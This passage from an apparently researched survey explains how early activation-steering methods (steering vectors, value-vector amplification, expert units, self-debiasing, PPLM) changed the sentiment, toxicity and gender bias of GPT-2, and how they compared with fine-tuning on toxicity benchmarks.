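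To test whether the vectors only store memorized sequences, the researchers compared recovery of 64 sentences from books, shuffled versions of those sentences, and 64 sequences of random tokens. Recovery was best for the real sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for the random tokens. They concluded that recovery also relies on what GPT-2 has learned about language, including word order.

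In a 2020 experiment, Subramani and Suresh found an error five times as large for random tokens as for real sentences, but the scores for random tokens were still high. GPT-2 had almost certainly never seen those random sequences, so the search must have put them into the vectors. The gap between random tokens and real sentences therefore doesn't show that a real sentence was in the model beforehand.

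Kuratov and colleagues offer a better explanation of the gap. They measured how improbable a text is under the model, in bits, and found that a vector can remove a roughly fixed number of bits, whatever the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta, this limit was about 4,900 bits for passages from books and 4,500 for random words. The model can reproduce a passage in full if the passage's total is below the limit. Prose takes fewer bits per token because the model can predict much of it unaided, so one vector could encode 1,568 tokens of prose but only 792 of random words. This also explains the order that Subramani and colleagues observed, because the vector stores what GPT-2 cannot predict, and a real sentence contains less of that than a shuffled one.

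Their experiment with shorter vectors also fits this account. They searched for vectors with fewer than 768 numbers and used a fixed random matrix to expand them to full length. The BLEU score was 43.43 with 192 numbers, 83.29 with 384, and 93.93 with 576. Short sentences could be reproduced at every size, while long ones failed first as the vectors got shorter. The researchers estimate that a vector of 384 numbers takes up 768 bytes, compared with 896 bytes for a sentence of 128 words stored as plain text. The full vector takes up 1,536 bytes, which is more than the sentence.

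### Do similar sentences have similar vectors?

A vector that stores a sentence could be useful for steering if its position reflected the sentence's meaning. Otherwise, there would be no reason to expect that moving the vector in some direction would make the sentence more positive.

Subramani and colleagues ran the search eight times for each of the 64 book sentences, from different random starting points. All eight vectors worked for 63 of the sentences. In a two-dimensional projection of the vectors for 20 sentences, those for the same sentence formed a tight cluster, well apart from the others. The average of a sentence's eight vectors also reproduced it almost perfectly, with a BLEU of 99.4. This is stronger evidence of clustering than the projection, which can distort distances, because the average of unrelated solutions would normally not be a solution.

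They then used a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity in meaning. The similarity between the steering vectors for the two sentences in each pair had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging GPT-2's ordinary final activations gave 0.26, and averaging those of BERT, a model often used to represent text, gave 0.47. A version of BERT trained to compare sentences reached 0.77. The steering vectors therefore contain some information about meaning but are a mediocre measure of it.

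Points between two vectors gave mixed results. One path led from "all was hot and good." to a complaint that a turkey sandwich was "kinda blah". At 70% of the way, GPT-2 wrote about the sandwich but still called it "pretty darn good", so the subject had changed before the opinion. Another path led from a sentence about a restaurant called Four Peaks to a remark about being young. Near the middle, GPT-2 wrote "four years ago", which is grammatical but has little to do with either sentence. Subramani and colleagues interpret it as a blend of the word "four" with the idea of time.

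It's doubtful that steering vectors for the same sentence lie close together in other models, as they did in the smallest GPT-2. Tarasov and colleagues searched for input vectors in newer models and found that equally good vectors for the same text were far apart and pointed in almost unrelated directions, even when the searches began at the same point and differed only in step size. Their texts were much longer, and they placed the vector at the input instead of in a middle layer, so the two results can both be correct.

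### Turning praise into complaint

The experiment closest to steering in the usual sense used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, found a vector for each, and averaged the vectors within each class. The difference between the averages is an offset that should point from one sentiment to the other:

offset = average of the positive vectors − average of the negative vectors

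To make a new negative sentence positive, they first searched for its own steering vector and then moved it:

z_new = z_sentence + λ × offset

For the opposite change they reversed the sign of the offset. The number λ sets the strength. They added the result after the attention step of layer 7, at the first position only. Two of their examples show the effect:

| λ | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
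|---|---|---|
| Original | the taste is excellent! | the desserts were very bland. |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter | the desserts were very tasty. |
| 2.0 | the taste is unpleasant. | the desserts were very tasty. |

The dessert sentence is the ideal case because only one adjective changes. The sentence about taste becomes repetitive at λ = 1.5 but recovers at 2.0, so overly strong steering doesn't fully explain the failure. Subramani and colleagues note that repetition became more common at high λ, and that changes from negative to positive were more fluent and accurate than the reverse.

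Changing a sentence's sentiment often removed its content too. "i highly recommend this place!" became "i was very disappointed", which no longer mentions a place. A sentence about fresh food and a good environment became "the food is bad" at strength 2.0 and "the food was produced in the past" at 2.5. For a reviewer who wanted to give zero stars, the most positive output at any strength up to 2.0 was a wish to give "a star".

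The text also does not change smoothly as the strength λ increases. At λ = 1, the vector has moved by the full difference between the two averages, but neither sentence in the table has changed. This is probably because GPT-2 picks the most probable token at every step, so the output stays the same until a different token becomes the most probable. Each sentence also has a region around its vector in which every point produces the same words. A user would have to try several strengths for each sentence and pick the best result.

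### Comparison with purpose-built systems

Subramani and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of rewritten sentences that a sentiment classifier trained on Yelp reviews assigns to the intended class. They also measured self-BLEU, the overlap between the rewritten sentence and the original. A higher λ tends to raise accuracy and lower the overlap, so they compared whole curves instead of single scores. Neither measure detects poor English, and a classifier would probably count "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter" as a successful change to negative.

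On these measures, the steering vectors performed about as well as four autoencoders, systems that learn to compress a sentence into a vector and reconstruct it. One was a 2017 system by Tianxiao Shen and colleagues, trained on labeled reviews. Another was Autobot, introduced in *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models* (2021), which also changes sentiment by adding an offset to a sentence's vector. The autoencoders had to be trained on Yelp reviews or pretrained on millions of tokens, while the steering vectors used 200 labeled sentences. Even with only 20 sentences, they were still competitive.

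A stronger group of systems, adapted from machine translation techniques, did significantly better than all of these. Subramani and colleagues say that the comparison is not direct, because those systems trained on the full Yelp training set and their developers used different test sentences. With that caveat, the steering vectors performed about as well as the weaker specialized systems while using much less data. Subramani and colleagues did not compare their method with prompting the model to rewrite the sentence. In the same month, *Prompt-and-Rerank* (2022) tested prompts on Yelp sentences with GPT-2 models of several sizes, including the smallest.

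Subramani and colleagues also tried 19 other kinds of rewriting, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. Their method scored higher than a fine-tuned GPT-2 on 7 of the 12 tasks for which both had a score, but the metric, BLEU-1, can reward copying the input because it counts shared words without regard to their order. They used a λ of 0.25, and many of the Yelp sentences had not changed at twice that strength. A system that copied its input would score almost perfectly on a task that moves a phrase from the front of a sentence to the back. The vectors scored 0.82 on that task, compared with 0.40 for the fine-tuned GPT-2, and copying may explain much of the difference.

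### From known sentences to new text

As in the 2019 work, each vector in the recovery experiments encodes a sentence that somebody has already written. Such vectors are of little use for writing something new, such as a polite answer to a customer's question, because the user would need to know the wording in advance.

Subramani and colleagues tried to generate new text with GPT-2 by sampling new vectors from the region where the known ones lie. They computed the mean and variance of each of the 768 numbers over 4,000 vectors from Yelp sentences, then used those statistics to draw 24 new vectors at random. Only 5 of the 24 produced full sentences. The others gave fragments such as "kitchen", "mobile" and "nomnomnom". Although all the source sentences were reviews, none of the five was a review, and one was a news report about refugees. The result shows that most of the region around the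 known vectors doesn't correspond to usable sentences, though drawing each number independently ignores any relationship between them, and the researchers acknowledge that a better sampling method might work.

Sentiment transfer comes closer to control because nobody specifies the new wording. But it still rewrites an existing sentence, and GPT-2 has to start from that sentence's vector. Turner and colleagues say the method's main drawback is that each vector requires a new gradient search. Later researchers avoided this by computing vectors from contrasting prompts.

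The offset could in principle be added to any prompt without the sentence vector. Subramani and colleagues did not test this, but Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) did in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, using Alpaca-7B, a model that answers questions. They searched for vectors for individual Yelp sentences, averaged them by sentiment, and added the difference between the averages while the model answered 49 open-ended prompts such as "Describe a piece of artwork." The answers shifted toward the intended sentiment, but less than with vectors computed from the model's recorded activations, and they were more often nonsensical or repetitive. One description of a fictional character, steered toward sadness with vectors from another set of comments, ended by repeating "sadly" over and over.

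Finding the vectors also took a lot of computing. To limit this, Konen and colleagues used only sentences of up to 50 characters and three of the model's layers. After 150 hours on one high-end graphics processor, they had 470 usable Yelp vectors for each of the three layers, which works out to about six minutes per vector. They call the original sentence-by-sentence procedure impractical for a model that has to respond to arbitrary input.

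There is also evidence that a vector that makes a model reproduce a text perfectly can disrupt the model's other abilities. When Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B short passages and four possible endings for each, it chose the right ending 62% of the time. Adding an input vector that encoded the same passage reduced accuracy to 41%, even though the passage was still available to the model. On exam questions that required written answers, accuracy fell to almost zero, while a random vector did hardly any harm. Blocking the model's access to the vector in its first few layers restored its accuracy on the passages but destroyed its ability to reproduce the text. The vector apparently forces a particular output by interfering with computations that the model needs for other tasks. The vectors for GPT-2 are added at a different place and may be less harmful, but Subramani and colleagues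 did not test how they affect the model's performance on other tasks.

They also did not test toxicity. They mention removing offensive content as a possible use, and the same arithmetic they used for sentiment could be tried with toxic and harmless sentences. But they warn that their method is not guaranteed to remove toxic content and that others could use it to produce such content. They advise users to address the underlying model's biases first and recommend against using the method in high-stakes settings, especially where it could cause harm.

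## Can turning up single neurons make a model less toxic?

Subramani and colleagues had to search for every steering vector, but each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 already contains thousands of vectors that it adds to the running representation. In March 2022, Geva and colleagues identified the words these value vectors promote and amplified ten that favor words such as "safe" and "thank". This cut the share of toxic continuations by almost half on prompts that usually provoke abuse. Researchers at Apple also steered GPT-2 by setting the activity of single neurons, but they chose neurons based on what those neurons detect in the input.

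### The words that a value vector promotes

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the fixed vector that neuron number i compares with x its key, kᵢ (unrelated to the keys in attention). The neuron adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by the activity mᵢ, which depends on the key:

mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The function f passes on large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into something close to zero.

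The final score of a word w is the dot product of x with the word's embedding e_w, so one neuron's contribution to it is a separate term:

e_w · (x + mᵢvᵢ) = e_w · x + mᵢ (e_w · vᵢ)

The number e_w · vᵢ depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it without giving the model any text. Sorting all 50,257 tokens by this number gives a ranked list of the words the neuron promotes. One value vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top of its list, and another has "which", "whose" and "whom". The activity mᵢ changes how strongly the neuron promotes these words but not their order.

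The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the neuron multiplies the word's unnormalized probability by exp(mᵢ × e_w · vᵢ). Suppose e_w · vᵢ is 0.8 for the word "thank", and someone raises the neuron's activity from 0.2 to 3. The exponent grows by 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24, which multiplies the unnormalized probability by e^2.24, or about 9. If "thank" had a probability of 1% and the scores of all other words stayed the same, its probability would rise to almost 9%. For a word with e_w · vᵢ = −0.5, the same change in activity would reduce the unnormalized probability to about a quarter.

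This calculation ignores layer normalization and the later layers, which respond to the changed x and can strengthen or cancel the effect. When Geva and colleagues compared each vector's top 30 tokens with and without normalization, the lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, while lists from value vectors and random vectors had almost nothing in common. The early layers are a more serious problem because, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues suggest, they may represent information in a different form from the last layer. If so, comparing the early layers' vectors with the output embeddings would mean little.

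### How many of the vectors make sense

To find out how often the lists are interpretable, Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors at random from each layer of the 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students in language processing looked at the top 30 tokens of each vector and marked as a concept any pattern that at least four tokens shared. They assigned 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for randomly generated vectors with the same mean and spread, so people find some patterns even in meaningless lists. The relative difference was larger for concepts based on meaning rather than grammar, at 24.9% against 4%. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, the students assigned 55.1% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors.

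Most of GPT-2's top tokens therefore fit no pattern that the students could recognize. Geva and colleagues think these figures are underestimates because the task was hard. Students spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector, and many of the tokens were rare words or word fragments shown without context. Steering a model with tens of thousands of value vectors takes only a few clear ones that promote the right words, so the average vector doesn't matter much.

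Reading single vectors also gives a limited picture of the model's behavior, because hundreds of neurons are active in each layer of the Wikipedia model at any time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues found that in at least 68% of cases, the word that a layer's total output promoted most was not the top word of any single neuron in that layer. Turning up a neuron adds to that total, but the neuron's label does not determine which word the layer will promote most.

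### Why they promoted polite words

Geva and colleagues used such labels to try to reduce toxicity by turning up vectors that promote non-toxic words, rather than turning down those that promote insults. They chose this approach because a word seemed to lose first place in the model's ranking mostly when other words overtook it, not when its own score was pushed down. They ran the 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 examples from Wikipedia and computed how much each of the ten most influential value vectors in each layer added to a word's score. When a word rose to first place and stayed there, these vectors added 1.3 to its score on average. When a word lost first place, they still added 0.1.

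Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words, so promoting harmless words should displace toxic ones. The pattern did not hold in the last two layers, where some vectors strongly suppressed the leading word. Their finding also describes how the model normally chooses words, which does not prove that turning down toxic vectors would fail. They did not try turning those vectors down, though other researchers later did.

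They picked the ten vectors by searching the lists of top tokens for words such as "safe" and "peace". They took the first coherent vectors they found, without trying to optimize the selection. One promotes "peaceful", "stable" and "calm", and another promotes "transparency", "disclosure" and "humility". Two promote forms of "thank", and one promotes "should", "MUST" and "ought". All ten come from layers 14 to 23 of the 24-layer GPT-2, the same size of model that PPLM had steered. This GPT-2 has 98,304 value vectors, so ten are about 0.01% of the total. During generation, they fixed the activity of each of the ten neurons at 3, which they describe as relatively high.

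For comparison, they also used Perspective to select value vectors. They submitted each vector's top 30 tokens to it as a comment, then drew ten vectors at random from those with a toxicity score below 0.1.

### Self-debiasing as a baseline

Geva and colleagues compared their vectors with two baselines, a word filter like the one Gehman and colleagues had used and the self-debiasing method from *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021). Self-debiasing changes GPT-2's output probabilities but not its activations.

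Self-debiasing uses the model's own knowledge of what toxic text looks like. For each new word, GPT-2 computes the probabilities twice. One computation uses the text as it stands, and the other puts a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front of it. That sentence encourages the model to write a threat, so threatening words become more likely. Self-debiasing then lowers the probability of exactly those words. If p(w) is the ordinary probability of a word and q(w) its probability after the added sentence, the new probability is

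p̃(w) ∝ p(w) × e^(λ (p(w) − q(w))) if q(w) is larger than p(w)

and p̃(w) ∝ p(w) otherwise. The constant λ sets the strength. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.10 after the added sentence. With λ = 50, self-debiasing multiplies its probability by e^(−4), which reduces it from 0.02 to about 0.0004 before rescaling. With λ = 10, the probability falls only to 0.009. To avoid several kinds of offensive text at once, the method repeats the second computation with a different description for each and applies the largest reduction.

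Schick and colleagues had two practical reasons for asking the model to be offensive and then avoiding what it suggested. Language models at the time handled negation badly. Also, a text that opens by saying it is not racist is probably about racism, so asking directly for text that is not racist would change the subject as well as the tone.

Self-debiasing works only if the model can recognize offensive text. When Schick and colleagues asked GPT-2 whether a text had one of six offensive qualities, the smallest version did no better than chance, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed with Perspective in 72.7% of cases. Geva and colleagues tested self-debiasing on a much smaller model, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

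### What the ten vectors achieved

Geva and colleagues tested all the methods on 1,225 sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* that had led a range of models to write highly toxic text. GPT-2 continued each with 20 tokens, and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity and five related qualities. For each of three of these six qualities, the table gives the share of continuations that scored above 0.5.

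| Method | Toxic | Profane | Threatening | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 58.5% | 52.5% | 16.4% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | 27.9% | 6.0% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors picked with Perspective | 52.7% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing (λ = 50) | 37.2% | 32.0% | 7.8% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | 32.3% | 16.3% | not reported |

The ten hand-picked vectors cut toxic continuations by 47%, compared with 37% for self-debiasing and 20% for the word filter. The filter did fairly well against profanity but had no effect on threats, such as Schick and colleagues' example "I'm going to hunt you down!"

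The vectors picked with Perspective show that turning up just any ten neurons isn't enough, since they cut toxicity by only 10%. They were probably close to a random choice among ordinary vectors, because a list of drinks or units of weight also gets a low toxicity score. The success of the hand-picked vectors therefore depended on which words they promote, which supports Geva and colleagues' reading of the value vectors. The support would be stronger if they had drawn several random sets, since a single set of ten can be unusual.

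The arbitrary vectors also raised perplexity by 2.1, compared with 3.6 for the hand-picked ones. Part of the increase apparently comes from forcing neurons to high activity, regardless of what they promote.

The lead over self-debiasing is less secure than the one over the word filter. The gap of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is large for 1,225 prompts. But Geva and colleagues ran self-debiasing at only one strength, and their own method raised perplexity more. Schick and colleagues tried several strengths on the largest GPT-2. At λ = 50, toxic continuations fell by 43% and perplexity rose from 17.5 to 19.2. At λ = 100, they fell by 52% and perplexity rose to 21.4. A stronger setting might have closed the gap in Geva and colleagues' test too, with a similar rise in perplexity.

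Geva and colleagues report no human ratings, so it is also unclear how the steered text read. The ten neurons stayed at 3 for every token, whether or not thanks or safety fit the context, and a continuation that thanks the reader for no reason would still get a low toxicity score. Schick and colleagues collected human ratings for self-debiasing at λ = 100, using 100 of the same prompts and three raters for each continuation. The raters judged 39.0% of the ordinary continuations and 19.7% of the self-debiased ones toxic, compared with 69% and 31% under Perspective. Perspective's rates were much higher, but the relative reduction was about the same. The raters also found the self-debiased text slightly more fluent and coherent than the original, even though perplexity had risen. Nobody checked whether the same holds for the ten neurons. If so, the reduction of almost half is real and the rise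 in perplexity may matter little.

Even by Perspective's measure, GPT-2 still continued three in ten of these prompts with toxic text. Geva and colleagues write that their method makes such text less likely but doesn't eliminate it, and that it "should not be used in the real world without further work and caution". The method doesn't remove anything the model has learned, and as with PPLM, anyone could reverse it to make the model more abusive.

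### The sentiment neuron

Researchers had controlled text with a single neuron before GPT-2 existed. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described a neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. Their model, a type of LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units, had been trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels.

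Radford and colleagues found the neuron when they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, with a penalty that favors using few of them. A single threshold on this unit sorted movie reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, and all 4,096 units together reached only 92.9%. When they fixed the unit at +1 during generation, the model produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money.

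The control was incomplete. Some reviews generated with the unit at −1 included praise, and one began with "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed samples but did not measure how often the reviews had the intended sentiment. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes the same technique as a way for an attacker to give fake reviews a chosen sentiment.

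Sentiment may have been an unusually easy case because the model was trained only on reviews, and knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps predict almost every sentence of a review. Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the model represented sentiment in such a separable way. Toxicity in general web text is more varied, and there was no reason to expect a single neuron to represent it.

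### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), researchers at Apple, extended the idea to transformers and to many concepts at once in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*. They looked for "expert units", neurons that detect a given concept. They worked with 1,641 concepts, each defined by a set of sentences that contain it and a set that do not. For "bird", for example, the sentences in the first set use the word in its ordinary sense.

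To find the expert units for a concept, they ran the model on all its sentences and recorded each neuron's highest response to any token in each sentence. They then treated each neuron as a classifier and ranked the sentences by that response. A good detector of birds puts the bird sentences at the top, and average precision measures how well it does so. At each bird sentence in the ranking, they calculated what share of the sentences up to and including it were about birds, then averaged these shares. If the only two bird sentences rank first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1.

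Larger models had more near-perfect detectors. Suau and colleagues defined 1,344 concepts, each by a word in a particular sense. The smallest GPT-2 had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997 for 24 of these concepts, and the 774-million-parameter version had one for 202. The team searched the outputs of both the attention and feed-forward layers, and found by far the most detectors in the first step of the feed-forward layers, where the activities m arise.

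Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff steered GPT-2 toward a concept by finding the neurons that best detect it and holding them, for every token, at the values they typically have when the concept is present. The original version used the median of those values, and the later version in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) used the mean. The method needs no classifier or gradients. The number of neurons held sets the strength of the steering.

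A language model writes more about football when the text so far has been about football, so forcing the football detectors should make GPT-2 continue as if football had already come up. In one example, the researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of their own abstract, which is about "expert units" in transformer models, and forced 50 football detectors. The continuation described models that "specialize in the shooting skills of throwing and catching".

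In another example, GPT-2 continued the opening "Once upon a time" with different numbers of units for "bird" turned up. With 40 units, the text still didn't mention a bird. With 60, GPT-2 wrote about "an invasion of house sparrows", and with 80 about "chicken-like air wings". With 200 units, or 0.05% of those in the model, the text collapsed into repetitions of "bird".

Expert units can distinguish between meanings of the same word, which a word list cannot do. Example sentences define each concept, so "lead" in a race and "lead" the metal have different expert units. Forcing the units for the race sense produced a passage about a driver or rider who started at the front, and forcing those for the metal produced one about layers of nickel, zinc and copper.

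The method also depends on how good the detectors are. For "smoke", "gold" and "retirement", the best unit had an average precision above 0.99, and the steered text was readable and included the concept. For "work", the best unit reached only 0.85, and the output degenerated into strings of "WORK". Suau and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate success and failure, and did not measure how often the method works across all the concepts.

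### The gender-bias tests

The 2022 paper included a systematic test, but of gender bias rather than toxicity. Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with 17 templates to get 1,037 sentence openings, such as "The nurse said that" and "The warrior desired that". GPT-2 tends to continue the first with "she" and the second with "he". For each opening, they forced more and more units for "woman" or "man", generating 100 continuations at each level, until the model was as likely to write "she" or "her" as "he" or "his".

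Reaching this balance took a median of only about 15 units when steering toward "woman" and about 4 when steering toward "man", out of more than 220,000 in the 24-layer GPT-2. At 30 units, the model wrote grammatical sentences that contradicted its own stereotype, such as "The nurse said that he was not in the mood."

They also brought PPLM and FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method for adjusting output probabilities, to the point of balance and compared the median perplexity of the text, as computed by the original GPT:

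| Method | Steering toward "woman" | Steering toward "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM with a word list | 288.2 | 262.5 |

The result for PPLM reflects the test more than the method. Suau and colleagues gave PPLM and FUDGE a one-word list, "woman" or "man", and then counted pronouns. Both methods could raise the probability of "she" only as a side effect of promoting "woman", so they had to steer very strongly. PPLM needed a median step size of 0.24 to balance the pronouns when steering toward "woman", but its text about science was already badly degraded at 0.1. Adding the pronouns to the list would have been an obvious remedy. Suau and colleagues expect that a longer list could improve both baselines, but say it isn't clear how to choose the words. Their own method had between 100 and 1,000 example sentences for each concept, much more information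 than one word.

The test also searched for the right number of units separately for each opening. Some setting balanced the pronouns each time, but a product's developers would have to choose the setting in advance. The number of units that balances "The nurse said that" would probably overshoot for a more neutral occupation. Suau and colleagues found that the more biased GPT-2 was about an occupation, the more units it took to balance the pronouns, with a correlation of magnitude 0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man". In principle, developers could measure the bias first and derive the number of units from it, but Suau and colleagues left this for future work.

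To check that the ranking matters, they replaced the 30 best detectors with the next 30, then the 30 after those, and so on, and also with random sets. The top 30 raised the probability of the desired pronoun the most, and the effect mostly declined further down the ranking. But units 121 to 150 worked better than those just before them when steering toward "man", as did units 91 to 120 when steering toward "woman", so ranking by average precision had placed some useful units too low. This check used only two openings, one about a nurse and one about a doctor.

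### Adding a concept is easier than removing one

Suau and colleagues also tried setting the expert units for a concept to zero, but report that this did not remove the concept from the text. This is plausibly because many neurons carry the same information. Strongly activating a few of them is enough to introduce birds into a story, but silencing a few leaves all the others working. The same would be true of insults, which is one more reason to promote polite words instead. Suau and colleagues named mitigating aggressive language as a direction for future research.

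*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues at Apple, 2024) found that weakening neurons that detect toxicity, in proportion to their accuracy, worked better than zeroing them on most models. *SGM* (2025) applied the same rule to models that process images as well as text.

### Choosing neurons by what they detect or by what they promote

Geva and colleagues and the Apple group intervened in almost the same way, by overriding the activities of a few neurons with constants. Geva and colleagues set the activity m itself, while the Apple group set the number from which the function f computes m. They differed mainly in how they picked the neurons. The Apple group looked at when a neuron is active, which depends on its key, and Geva and colleagues looked at which words it promotes, which depends on its value vector.

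If every neuron promoted the concept it detects, the two rules would select the same neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested how closely keys and values match in the 16-layer Wikipedia model. For each neuron, they compared the word that its value vector promotes most with the word that came next in the training text that activated it most. In layers 1 to 10, the two words were almost never the same. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times the rate expected by chance. The test is strict, because it doesn't count neurons that promote a related word.

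The two rules also select from different parts of the network. Suau and colleagues found most of their detectors in the early layers of GPT-2, while Geva and colleagues' ten vectors all come from the later layers.

Later research on a different kind of component suggests that what a neuron promotes is the better guide. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied features from sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, a newer family of models from Google. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that split a model's activations into a larger number of components, each ideally with one meaning. Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores. The input score is high if the feature responds to the same words that its vector is predicted to promote. The output score is high if turning the feature up on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", actually makes those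 words more likely. Few features scored high on both. Keeping only the features with the highest output scores roughly doubled the number of intended words in steered text, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

One of their examples also shows how Geva and colleagues' selection could fail. A feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary" and also had "primary" at the top of its list of promoted words. Both selection rules would have picked it to make a model write "primary". At moderate strength, it had no visible effect, and at high strength, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A readable list of words is therefore not enough in the early layers, where even a clear label can describe what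 a feature detects rather than what it makes the model write. Geva and colleagues avoided most of this problem, perhaps unintentionally, because their ten vectors were in the second half of the network.

Single neurons are still worth studying now that sparse autoencoders exist. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a model's own feed-forward neurons are almost as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. Choosing components by a statistical score alone also remains a weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, for several steering methods and tasks, the highest-scoring features are not the best set to turn up.

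## How did steering compare with fine-tuning on the same toxicity tests?

PPLM was the only activation-level method in the main comparisons with fine-tuning between 2019 and 2022, and its results varied widely. It beat fine-tuning in 2020 but had almost no effect in a test a year later. In a third test, which PPLM's first author helped to run, it reduced toxicity moderately. Subramani and colleagues ran no toxicity test on their steering vectors, and Geva and colleagues compared their ten value vectors only with a word filter and self-debiasing, neither of which changes the model's weights.

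### PPLM against reinforcement learning in 2019

The earliest comparison tested positive sentiment rather than toxicity. Dathathri and colleagues used the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues had trained with RLHF to write positive text. They had it write three texts for each of 15 openings, such as "The lake", and paired each text with one from PPLM. Annotators judged the pairs in the same way as in the paper's other tests. By majority vote, they judged 84.4% of PPLM's texts positive (38 of 45), compared with 13.3% of the RLHF model's (6 of 45).

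PPLM had an advantage because each of its texts was the best-ranked of several attempts, while the RLHF model made one attempt per text. In the separate test of PPLM's components, ranking nearly doubled the success rate of steering on sentiment, and it would probably have helped the RLHF model too.

The RLHF model's low score is also hard to reconcile with the automatic evaluation. A sentiment classifier trained on movie reviews rated 77.8% of its texts positive, close to the 78.8% accuracy that PPLM with ranking achieved across both sentiments. The pairing alone doesn't explain the discrepancy, since annotators could mark both texts as positive, and PPLM and CTRL both scored at least 70% when paired with each other. However, the RLHF model's texts had a perplexity of 217, compared with 47 for PPLM. The model may have written odd text that had enough positive words to be classified as positive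 but didn't seem positive to readers. The result comes from 45 texts by one downloaded model, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

### How the toxicity benchmark works

Gehman and colleagues took the sentences for *RealToxicityPrompts* from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored each sentence for toxicity with Perspective, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and split every sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts have a toxicity score of at least 0.5, and the other 77,000 count as non-toxic.

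At least a third of the non-toxic prompts must come from toxic sentences, because half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole but only about a fifth of the prompts are. For example, the prompt "So, I'm starting to think she's full" is harmless, but an obscenity is a likely next word. The benchmark therefore overstates how often a model would produce toxic text in everyday use, though this matters less when comparing methods.

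For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores them all. If Mᵢ is the highest of the 25 scores for prompt number i, the two measures are

expected maximum toxicity = average of Mᵢ over all prompts

probability of toxicity = share of prompts for which Mᵢ is at least 0.5

Both measures depend only on the worst continuation of each prompt. This suits a developer who worries about a single offensive output, but it makes rare failures look common. If 2.6% of a model's continuations were toxic, on every prompt alike, its probability of toxicity over 25 continuations would be 1 − 0.974²⁵, or 0.48. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on the toxic ones. Geva and colleagues reported the share of individual continuations that were toxic, on a small set of especially difficult prompts, so their result is not on the same scale.

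### PPLM beats fine-tuning in 2020

Gehman and colleagues compared PPLM with domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). For DAPT, they scored a large collection of web documents with Perspective, kept the least toxic 2% (about 150,000 documents), and trained GPT-2 on them for three more rounds. On the non-toxic prompts, DAPT reduced the probability of toxicity from 0.48 to 0.23, and PPLM reduced it to 0.17. PPLM also did better on the toxic prompts, where the probability was 0.49, compared with 0.59 for DAPT.

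Simpler methods did much worse. On the non-toxic prompts, the word filter reached 0.43, and a method that adjusted each token's output score based on its learned association with toxic text reached 0.39. No method was reliable, and 327 prompts led every model, detoxified or not, to write at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more.

PPLM's lead over DAPT is doubtful because the two methods ran under different conditions:

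| | PPLM, 2020 | DAPT, 2020 | PPLM, 2021 | DAPT, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of GPT-2 | 355 million | 124 million | 774 million | 774 million |
| Continuations per prompt | 10 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Tokens to draw from | 10 most probable | top 90% of probability | top 90% of probability | top 90% of probability |
| Number of prompts | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Result on non-toxic prompts | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.518 | 0.360 |

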